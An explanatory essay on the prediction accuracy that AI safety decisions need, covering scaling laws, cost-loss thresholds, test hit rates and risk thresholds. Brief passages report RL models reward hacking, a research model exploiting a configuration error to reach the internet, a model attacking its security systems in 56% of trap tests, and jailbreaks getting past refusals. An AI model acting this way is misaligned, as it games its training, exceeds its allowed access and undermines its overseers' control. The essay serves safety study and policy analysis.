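# How Accurate Predictions Must Be for Different AI Safety Decisions

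## Four safety decisions and the predictions behind them

People who build or regulate large AI models have to predict how well a model will handle text, what tasks it will manage, and whether it will do harm before they can observe it in use. One reason is cost. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a developer can typically afford to train its largest model only once, so it must choose the settings beforehand using evidence from smaller models. Safety staff face a similar problem when they use a few weeks of tests to predict how a model will act with millions of users.

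These predictions differ in reliability, meaning how often a method's predictions are right and how close they come in the conditions where people use them. The decisions also differ in how much reliability they need. A wrong guess about a training setting wastes computing time, while one about whether a model will break into other people's computers can hurt people who had no part in the decision.

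### How developers make a large model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, and a training procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next.

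The model's loss is its average error at this task. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss on text outside the training data. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

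Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Models can learn to exploit gaps in the grading. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this "reward hacking" as getting high rewards without achieving the intended outcome. OpenAI counts RL runs on its most advanced models among its riskiest work, because these runs can combine a capable model with tools and network access.

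Evaluation means testing a model's abilities and behaviour. Developers use standard sets of problems, experts, or people paid to provoke bad behaviour, and they test models both during and after training.

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose and the model does not learn. They include the number of examples in each update, the width and depth of the network, and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters.

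### The decisions

Choosing hyperparameters is the most routine of the four decisions. Hoffmann and colleagues had as much computation available as an earlier model, Gopher, had used. They could train a large network on a modest amount of text or a smaller network on more. They chose 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for their model, Chinchilla. Gopher had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text.

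A second kind of decision sets a threshold, the level of computation, capability or risk at which extra duties or safeguards begin. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one such threshold, the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in the company's safety rules. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Anyone who sets such a threshold is predicting that models below it need only lighter safeguards, and that evaluators will be able to tell whether a model has reached it.

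Another decision is whether to start or continue a training run. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run on 28 August. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A decision to proceed depends partly on predictions about a model that training has not yet produced, and partly on a prediction that its containment will hold during training.

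The last decision, whether to approve deployment, is on the whole the most demanding. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. OpenAI had to use tests run inside the company to predict how the model would behave outside it.

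### A scaling law, worked through

The best-known tool for such predictions is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or the computation behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to more than 400 training runs:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term with *N* is the added loss from the network's finite size, and the term with *D* is the added loss from finite training data. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B* and the exponents *a* and *b* by fitting the curve to measured losses.

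In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from a graph in the original paper. They found *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, with *N* = 70 billion parameters and *D* = 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.082 and the data penalty is 0.075. The predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97, which is a perplexity of 7.2. Doubling the parameters would cut the size penalty by a little over a fifth, and doubling the tokens would cut the data penalty by about the same proportion.

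Training takes about 6*ND* operations, which for Chinchilla is 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With that budget fixed, a larger *N* means a smaller *D*, and the loss is lowest where *a* times the size penalty equals *b* times the data penalty. Chinchilla is close to that point, with products of 0.0283 and 0.0275.

The original paper's constants were worse. Besiroglu and colleagues attributed this to rounding in the published version and to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. The original team confirmed the early stopping. The table below gives the predicted losses for three ways of allocating Chinchilla's compute budget, using the refitted constants and the original ones before rounding.

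| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, refitted constants | Loss, original constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.992 | 1.958 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| 40 billion | 2.45 trillion | 1.977 | 1.918 |

The two fits differ on Chinchilla's loss by 0.05, which is more than the entire spread among the three candidates in either column. Yet in both, the 280-billion-parameter model, which closely resembles Gopher, has the highest predicted loss. Someone deciding only whether to build a smaller model than Gopher would therefore have reached the right answer with either fit. Hoffmann and colleagues built one, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. The fits don't settle the choice between 70 and 40 billion parameters, because those predicted losses differ by less than 0.004 and their order depends on which fit is used.

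### Four forms of prediction

A ranking is a prediction about which option is better. It can be right despite large errors if they shift all the options the same way, but it fails when the options are close. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used rankings to decide where to put a network's normalization layers, which keep the values passing through the network in a steady range. They concluded from experiments on models of at most 268 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, that placing these layers before the main operations of each block works better as models grow. The field had previously taken years to settle that question. They warn against extrapolating the loss itself from such small models, because small errors compound.

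A point estimate puts a number on the outcome, such as a loss of 1.97 or a score of 80% on an exam. This is harder to get right than a ranking, and a formula designed for rankings may give inaccurate numbers. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* criticizes Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for this.

 

The 2026 paper notes that the formula is meant for choosing a ratio of parameters to data. It also reports that the formula's loss predictions become less accurate as the gap in compute between the runs used to fit it and the predicted run grows.

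Even a sound ranking applies only to the question it was made to answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that still presents the formula as standard, stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run.

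A threshold requires a prediction of which side of a line a model is on. The exact value hardly matters if the model is far from the line, but matters a great deal if it is near. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was over the line. Part of the evidence was a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. A perfect score is a poor estimate of a model's exact ability, which may extend well beyond the test, but it helps show which side of a line the model is on. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test's material in training, so it added newer flaws and expert assessments.

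Deciding whether to deploy a model often requires an upper bound on how often a rare, harmful failure will happen. OpenAI set traps for its models by giving them very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of tests that simulated the original test environment, and Astra did so in none. This is very clear evidence that Astra does better than Sol on these tests, but the bound on Astra's failure rate depends on the number of tests. If a failure has probability *p* on each independent try, the probability of no failures in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. A thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar tasks, even on the generous assumption that real tasks resemble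 the tests.

OpenAI's misuse figures show the same split. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra is clearly better at refusing, but 8.5% of the requests still got past this layer of defence, and OpenAI relies on further layers to catch them.

### Averages, single cases and worst cases

Loss is an average over many tokens, and a good forecast of an average may give almost no information about any one case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes predicting AI systems' performance and safety as a separate research field, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an expected performance of 62.5%. System A's success depends on how winding the road is, so a passenger who looks at the map can tell fairly well whether the trip will go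 wrong. System B's success depends on fog. Predicting how systems C and D will do requires knowing about both the road and the fog. No simple rule based on those two features captures when systems E and F will succeed. A buyer who knows only the average cannot tell the six apart, though A is much safer to own than F because its owner can stay home when the route is bad.

The paper defines unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any predictor from a given family can achieve within a given budget. By this definition, system C is hard to predict from one feature and easier to predict from two. Some error may remain whatever the method. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the best forecast is a 0.7 chance of heads every time, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

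Predictions about single cases are also more useful than predictions of averages, because a developer can average them or search them for the worst case, but can't recover single cases from an average. The developer can also use them to identify what the paper calls a validity envelope, the conditions under which the system will predictably work. Even an unreliable system can be useful if the developer refuses to operate it outside those conditions.

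An average-case prediction states what usually happens, while a worst-case prediction bounds the worst that can happen in any situation it covers, however uncommon. One catastrophe in a million uses barely changes an average, but it may be the only outcome that matters to a safety decision. Attackers widen the gap between the average and the worst case because they search for requests that work instead of choosing them at random. Much current research on training aims to predict averages. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of neural networks is emerging, and describe the work behind it as favouring accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. That priority is sensible for a science of training, but it doesn't provide the worst-case bounds that the most demanding safety decisions require.

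### Partial empirical understanding

Scaling laws are the clearest example of partial empirical understanding, in which researchers have measured regularities in training but have no theory that explains them or predicts where they fail. Within a family of similar networks, the loss falls along a smooth power-law curve as network size, data and computation grow. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why this happens or what determines the exponents. Researchers have proposed explanations, most of them based on structure in the data, but none can reliably predict the exponents from a description of the data and the network across realistic settings, so researchers must train a set of models and measure the exponents.

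Knowledge of this sort can be very useful. Simon and colleagues point out that physicists and chemists found many of their laws, including Kepler's and Boyle's, as regularities in measurements and understood them only later. But a smooth fit doesn't reveal a curve's limits or errors in the experiments behind it. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues also found smooth power laws, and recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times the data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed much of the difference to the earlier team's use of a single learning-rate schedule for all its runs, which made short training look worse than it was. In the meantime, developers had built a generation of models that were too large for their data.

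Mistakes like that waste money and reduce performance, but a later experiment can correct them. A mistaken release or a run that escapes its containment may be harder to correct. A precaution that takes few resources can be worth taking even on a weak forecast. Whether partial empirical understanding can already support each of the four decisions therefore depends on how much harm an error would do, and on how well the measured regularities have held outside the range where researchers first measured them.

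## The view that the cost of error sets the accuracy needed

One view is that the reliability a safety decision needs depends on the consequences of being wrong. A forecast can be judged accurate enough only for a particular person, given the choice they face and what they could lose. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how closely it matches what happened, from its value, which is how much it helps somebody make a better decision. Weather forecasters and doctors have worked out the arithmetic that connects the two, and it applies to AI, though imperfectly.

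### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a road authority must decide each evening whether to grit the roads. Gritting costs *C* whether or not ice forms. If ice forms on untreated roads, the authority bears a loss *L*. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, compares the two choices on occasions when the probability of the bad event is *p*. Taking the precaution costs *C* every time. Doing nothing costs *L* on a fraction *p* of those occasions and nothing on the rest, which averages *pL*. The precaution is therefore the cheaper policy when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

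$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. Anders Ångström wrote about the usefulness of weather warnings in 1922, and Allan Murphy developed the rule for probability forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, guidance from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the same rule, advising users to protect themselves whenever the probability exceeds their own ratio.

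These ratios vary a good deal. Richardson cites earlier studies that estimated 12.5% for winter gritting, 3% for drying raisins and 2% to 5% for orchard owners. By these estimates, a 6% chance of damaging weather is high enough for an orchard owner to act on, but a road authority should ignore the same chance of ice.

The same forecast can therefore be valuable to one person and useless to another. Richardson gives the example of yes-or-no forecasts, made five days ahead, of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 30% got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, while those with ratios below 20% or above 60% got none. A forecast of "no rain" left too much risk for people with a lot to lose, and a forecast of "rain" was wrong too often for people whose precautions were expensive. Probability forecasts did better for all of these users,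 because each could act at a different threshold.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that it rains about 20% of the times the forecaster says 20%. Weather forecasters can check this against a long record and correct any bias. The simplest version of the rule also assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles from *C*/*L* to 2*C*/*L*.

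Another assumption is that the user cares only about average expense over many occasions. This is reasonable for a road authority that faces ice every winter, but much less reasonable for a catastrophe that could happen only once. To address this, Richardson replaces money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is to the person deciding. A person's threshold is then the highest chance of the worst outcome they would accept to avoid paying *C* for certain. Risk-averse people, who Richardson thinks are probably the majority, have a threshold below *C/L*.

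Doctors face much the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Pauker and Kassirer worked out a threshold for this, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a net benefit *B*, and treating one who does not have it does a net harm, here called *h*. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which means

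$$p > \frac{1}{1 + B/h}$$

If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of disease is above 5%. This rule is equivalent to the cost-loss rule. A precaution saves *L* − *C* if the danger is real and wastes *C* if it is not, and substituting these for *B* and *h* gives a threshold of *C/L*.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that if an outcome such as a blood clot already defines the disease, it must not be counted in both the probability and the benefit. A similar mistake is easy to make with AI. If *p* is the probability that a model *can* build a serious cyberattack, *L* can't be the full damage from such an attack, because people might never use the model for one. Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients weigh the harms of treatment differently from the harms of disease. A patient who minds the treatment's harms twice as much has twice the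 threshold, so two patients with the same forecast can reasonably choose differently.

### When a rough forecast is enough

If a precaution costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the probability of harm is above 1%. A forecast of 3% to 30% is very rough, but it is enough to justify the precaution because the whole range is above 1%. Narrowing the range to between 11% and 12% would not change the decision. A forecast of 0.1% to 10% spans far fewer percentage points, but it is not enough to decide because it includes values both below and above 1%.

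With a cost-loss ratio of 20%, the results for the two forecasts are reversed. The range from 0.1% to 10% is now entirely below the threshold, so the precaution isn't worth taking, while the range from 3% to 30% includes the threshold and leaves the decision open. Accuracy matters when the forecast is close to the threshold, and the stakes determine the threshold.

Someone whose forecast leaves the question open still has to choose. If they can say how likely each part of the range is, they can apply the rule to the average probability. Suppose the ratio is 1% again, and they think there is a 10% chance that the true probability is 10% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. The average is 1.09%, just high enough to justify the precaution. The higher probability accounts for almost all of that average, even though they think it unlikely. When the ratio is low, uncertainty about the size of a risk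 can therefore be a reason to act.

### How good a test has to be

A developer can also test a model first and take the precaution only if the test flags a danger. Call the share of dangerous models that the test flags its hit rate, *H*, and the share of harmless models that it flags its false-alarm rate, *F*. If the precaution fully prevents the loss, the expected cost per model is

$$pHC + p(1-H)L + (1-p)FC$$

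The three terms are the cost of precautions against real dangers, the losses from dangers the test misses, and the cost of precautions wasted on harmless models.

The table shows the expected costs for three sizes of loss, assuming that 2% of models are dangerous, the precaution costs 1, and the test has a false-alarm rate of 10%. It leaves out the cost of the test itself.

| Loss if a danger gets through | Never take the precaution | Always take it | Follow a test with a 90% hit rate | Hit rate needed to beat "always" |
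|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 2.12 | 95.6% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1 | 20.12 | 99.6% |

A test that catches nine in ten dangerous models cuts the expected cost by about two-thirds when the loss is 100. When the loss is 1,000, the developer would do better to ignore the test and always take the precaution. This is because a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 2% to 0.23%, which is below the 1% threshold for taking the precaution when the loss is 100, but above the 0.1% threshold when it is 1,000.

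Expressed as a miss rate, the requirement is

$$1-H < \frac{(1-p)(1-F)C}{p(L-C)}$$

A tenfold increase in the loss therefore cuts the tolerable miss rate to roughly a tenth. A tenfold fall in the share of dangerous models almost exactly offsets this, so the developer needs a fair idea of how common dangerous models are as well as how good the test is. The false-alarm rate also matters, but less. With a loss of 100, raising it from 10% to 50% raises the required hit rate from 55% to 75%.

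High hit rates are also hard to demonstrate. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a test's hit rate is at least 55% must run it on six dangerous models without a miss, by the same arithmetic that limits what a thousand clean tests can show. 95.6% takes 67 models, and 99.6% takes about 680. Developers don't have hundreds of relevant models that they know are dangerous. They can deliberately train models to misbehave as substitutes, but they would have to assume that the test works equally well on models that became dangerous in some other way. Even a well-measured hit rate may not last if people are trying to evade the test.

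In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer also derived a lower threshold, below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and an upper one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. A test is useful only between the two, because its result can't change the decision outside that range. With a loss of 100, the 90% test from the table is useful for starting probabilities from 0.11% to 8.3%. With a loss of 1,000, the range is 0.011% to 0.89%, so a developer who starts at 2% should take the precaution whatever the test would show. Pauker and Kassirer also accounted for the risks of testing, which narrow the range. The risks of an AI test that gives a capable model real hacking tools would narrow it too.

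### Stopping and going ahead

A test can be accurate enough to justify stopping a project but not accurate enough to justify going ahead. Suppose again that the danger would bring a loss of 1,000 and stopping a loss of 1, so the threshold for stopping is 0.1%. A developer who puts the probability of danger at 0.05% has no reason to stop. If the 90% test then flags the model, the probability rises to about 0.45%, and the developer should stop, even though the model is still more than 99% likely to be harmless. If another developer starts at 2% and the test does not flag the model, the probability falls to 0.23%, which is still too high to go ahead.

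This asymmetry arises because stopping causes a small loss compared with the one it could prevent. It would reverse if stopping caused a large loss. For example, withdrawing a system that hospitals depend on might do 60% as much harm as it would prevent, and the evidence would then have to show that harm from keeping the system was more likely than not.

A record without accidents is often weaker evidence for going ahead than it looks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster, and that those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch, at the 95% confidence level.

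Being able to correct a mistake later greatly lowers the accuracy needed. If a developer can detect harm and withdraw the model after a tenth of the damage, the loss falls from 1,000 to 100 and the hit rate needed falls from 95.6% to 55%. This only works if the harm is visible and the developer can act in time. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's parameters, nobody can recall every copy.

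A pause is usually easier to reverse, as when OpenAI resumed training in October 2026. A developer who pauses by mistake loses time but can use some of it to run better tests. But a pause can do lasting harm, for instance if a less careful competitor takes the lead, and *C* should include that harm.

When a mistake can't be corrected, regulators often add a safety margin. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the margin should be larger the more consequential and irreversible the harm is. With a tenfold margin, a precaution that the cost-loss rule calls for at a probability of 1% would be taken at 0.1%. The margin protects against underestimating the risk but leads to more unnecessary precautions. Some regulators also become stricter as accidents get larger. The Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues describe becomes a hundred times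 stricter when deaths rise tenfold, going from one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people to one in 10 million for one that kills 100.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues, who work on AI governance, want developers of the most capable general-purpose models to say in advance how much risk is too much. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that a model not raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is defined by what the model can do. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but the harm they lead to also depends on who uses the model and how well society has prepared.

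Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries with two such limits require operators to reduce risks between them until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means adding safeguards until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is more demanding than the cost-loss rule, which would let operators stop once the next safeguard cost slightly more than it saved.

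A company can feed a risk threshold into a decision directly. Before releasing a model, it estimates the risk and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, it adds safeguards and estimates again. It can also use the threshold indirectly, to set its capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues describe this in steps:

1. Define the acceptable level of risk.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm, such as from biological knowledge to a weapon and then to deaths.
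3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable level unless the company added safeguards.

When the company later makes a decision about a particular model, it has to test only for that capability.

They prefer the indirect use for now because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. In either use, they say, a risk threshold should inform a decision, not determine it. A company that crosses one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it would not be automatically barred from going ahead. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds could play a larger role.

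One reason to set the limit beforehand is that a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Another is that a shared unit, such as expected deaths, lets the company spend its safety budget consistently across cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers. But a fixed limit also creates an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or that companies could split a risk into stages and ask separate assessors about each. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much a model helps attackers come up with the idea, and another how much it helps them acquire the material.

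Choosing the number is difficult too. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances is a probability of one in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in a billion. An estimate of one in 10 million would be within the British limit but above the Swiss one.

Even better testing also can't show that a system meets a very strict limit. Showing from flight hours alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without one. Aircraft engineers can draw on what they know about individual parts and how they fail, but nobody can yet do that for a large neural network. The analysis itself may also be mistaken. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong and the true risk is 10%. The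 overall risk is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possible mistake.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Some critics reject this approach for the most serious risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, write that "the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction against (quoted in Casper and colleagues). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should keep their options open and not act on speculative estimates.

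The objection about calibration has merit. The cost-loss rule works for weather because forecasters can compare their probabilities with what happened, which nobody can do for human extinction. A threshold of one in a million would mean little if two competent assessors' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that people can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event from parts that do have precedents. Extinction caused by AI would require someone to build an AI more capable than people, the AI's goals to conflict with human interests, and the conflict to end in extinction. As precedents for these three parts, Tokson points to the tasks at which AI already does better than people, existing systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend, and species that humans and invasive animals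 have wiped out. Multiplying the probabilities of the parts gives an estimate for the whole.

The method gives people something definite to argue about, but it isn't very precise. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 20% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The product is 1%. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be anywhere from 0.125% to 8%. That range is narrow enough for a decision with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1%, because all of it lies above the ratio, but too wide for one with a ratio of 1%, which falls inside it.

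Tokson also cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% probability to human extinction or something equivalent. He accepts that this is a best guess. Agreement among experts gives a guess more weight, but it doesn't show that their past predictions were accurate.

Casper and colleagues respond to the demand for better evidence by arguing that the evidence needed depends on the kind of regulation. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Limited understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because registering models,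 reporting incidents and commissioning outside assessments produce the missing evidence. Mistakenly requiring a company to register a model would only cause it some unnecessary paperwork.

This fits the cost-loss rule, since a measure that imposes little burden has a low threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against a burdensome measure, such as a ban, where the decision may depend on whether the risk is 0.5% or 5%. It also applies less to narrower questions for which data exist, such as how often a model refuses a forbidden request.

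A developer who goes ahead without a precaution is acting as if the risk were below the cost-loss ratio, even if they refuse to put a number on it. Koessler and colleagues similarly point out that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they state it.

The dispute is partly political. Tokson quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and objects that this would invalidate a large share of existing law. Better forecasts might make fewer beliefs controversial, but would not settle how much agreement a government needs before it limits freedom.

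### Precaution without calculation

An objection from the opposite direction is that perhaps governments should take precautions without calculating at all, because the probabilities are so uncertain and the possible loss is so large. Tokson defends a version of this called maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. In the earlier example, the worst result of taking a fully effective precaution is a cost of 1, and the worst result of doing without it is a loss of 1,000. The maximin choice is therefore to take the precaution, however unlikely the loss is.

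That appeals to someone who can't assign weights to the values in a range such as 0.1% to 10%. Tokson notes that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without fully quantifying the risks. In 2024 he called SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. The Californian bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

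However, Tokson applies maximin only to technologies that create a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. Without some such condition, maximin could forbid almost anything, because people can imagine a catastrophic result of most activities. Deciding whether a risk is trivial requires a rough judgement about its probability, so this version of maximin makes the calculation much simpler but does not eliminate it.

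Maximin also works only when the precaution's own worst outcome is mild. A long ban on an AI system might delay a medical treatment or let a reckless competitor take over the field. If both choices could end in disaster, comparing the worst outcomes gives no clear answer unless policymakers also consider how likely each one is. Tokson himself accepts that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the benefits it blocked were probably greater than the harms. Maximin and the cost-loss rule will usually lead to the same decision when a precaution sacrifices little and can be reversed. They lead to different decisions when the precaution sacrifices a lot and the probability of harm, though very uncertain, is probably small.

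### The benefits of deployment

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will ever approve an advanced system on evidence of its safety alone. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and these researchers don't expect any argument about AI to be as dependable as that calculation. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, might still leave a risk that nobody would accept without some benefit in return. The decision would then depend partly on what deployment would achieve. Some of these researchers think a 1% to 5% risk of disaster could be worth taking if the alternative were an imminent war, though they also find that much risk horrifying.

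The cost-loss rule can accommodate this, because the cost of not deploying a system includes the benefits that people give up. If those benefits are worth 1 and the possible loss is 1,000, the company should hold the system back when the probability of disaster exceeds 0.1%. If the benefits are worth 50, the threshold rises to 5%. A company that overestimates the benefits fiftyfold will accept fifty times as much risk, so forecasts of the benefits need as much scrutiny as forecasts of the harm. The researchers who make this argument want companies to state the case for the benefits carefully, because otherwise the decision will probably rest on a chief executive's impression that the company has done enough.

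Competition makes the benefits particularly easy to exaggerate. A company may argue that its own release adds little danger because a rival will soon release something similar. Koessler and colleagues warn that if risk estimates take this into account, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A company can estimate *C* from its own accounts, but they point out that much of *L* would fall on people outside the company that released the model. For that reason, they would rather have regulators set the thresholds.

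## The view that measured regularities suffice when steps are small

Developers can use the cost-loss rule to work out how reliable a forecast has to be, but not how to get one. Some companies building the largest models think they can manage without a theory of neural networks, provided each new system goes only a little beyond the ones they have already measured. They extend a known regularity a short way, observe the result, and correct their predictions before the next step.

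OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, according to its 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*. Anyone who expects a leap can only practice for it by treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls "iterative deployment".

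### The argument and its premises

The argument has four steps, and each needs something to be true of the world:

1. Each new system differs modestly from the last. For this, capabilities must rise smoothly with the resources that go into them, and developers must add those resources gradually.
2. Regularities measured on existing systems hold over the short distance to the next one. Whatever produces the regularity must go on working in the same way.
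3. When a prediction is wrong, the error shows up early and cheaply. People must be watching, the harm must become visible while it is small, and somebody must be able to stop it.
4. Each correction improves the next prediction. The next system must fail for similar reasons, and developers need enough time to learn the lesson before they build it.

A scaling law shows why short extrapolations are safer. Suppose researchers have misjudged the exponent on compute by 0.01. For a model trained with *k* times as much compute, their estimate of the reducible loss, the part that more training could remove, is then off by a factor of *k* to the power 0.01, or 7.2% at a thousand times the compute. If a developer instead covered the same distance in six steps, each multiplying compute by about 3.2, and started each prediction from the loss just measured, each prediction would be off by at most about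 1.2%. This works because the curve is smooth. A developer taking short steps would still run into any sudden break in the curve, though perhaps with less at stake.

### Whether systems improve smoothly

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the first premise the "approximate continuity assumption". Under this assumption, general capabilities should scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. If this is right, safety methods don't have to work on arbitrarily capable systems, although developers still need foresight.

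Part of the evidence for this view is that large jumps have been rare in measures of technological progress generally. Ordinary scaling has also tended not to produce sudden, large jumps in AI capabilities on sufficiently broad benchmarks. But a broad benchmark averages many skills, so it can rise smoothly while one skill improves abruptly, and that skill might be a dangerous one.

The assumption also allows progress to accelerate. If AI systems made research much faster, each model could be a modest advance on the last in computation and effort, yet arrive only weeks later. The first premise would still hold, but developers might no longer have time to learn from one system before building the next.

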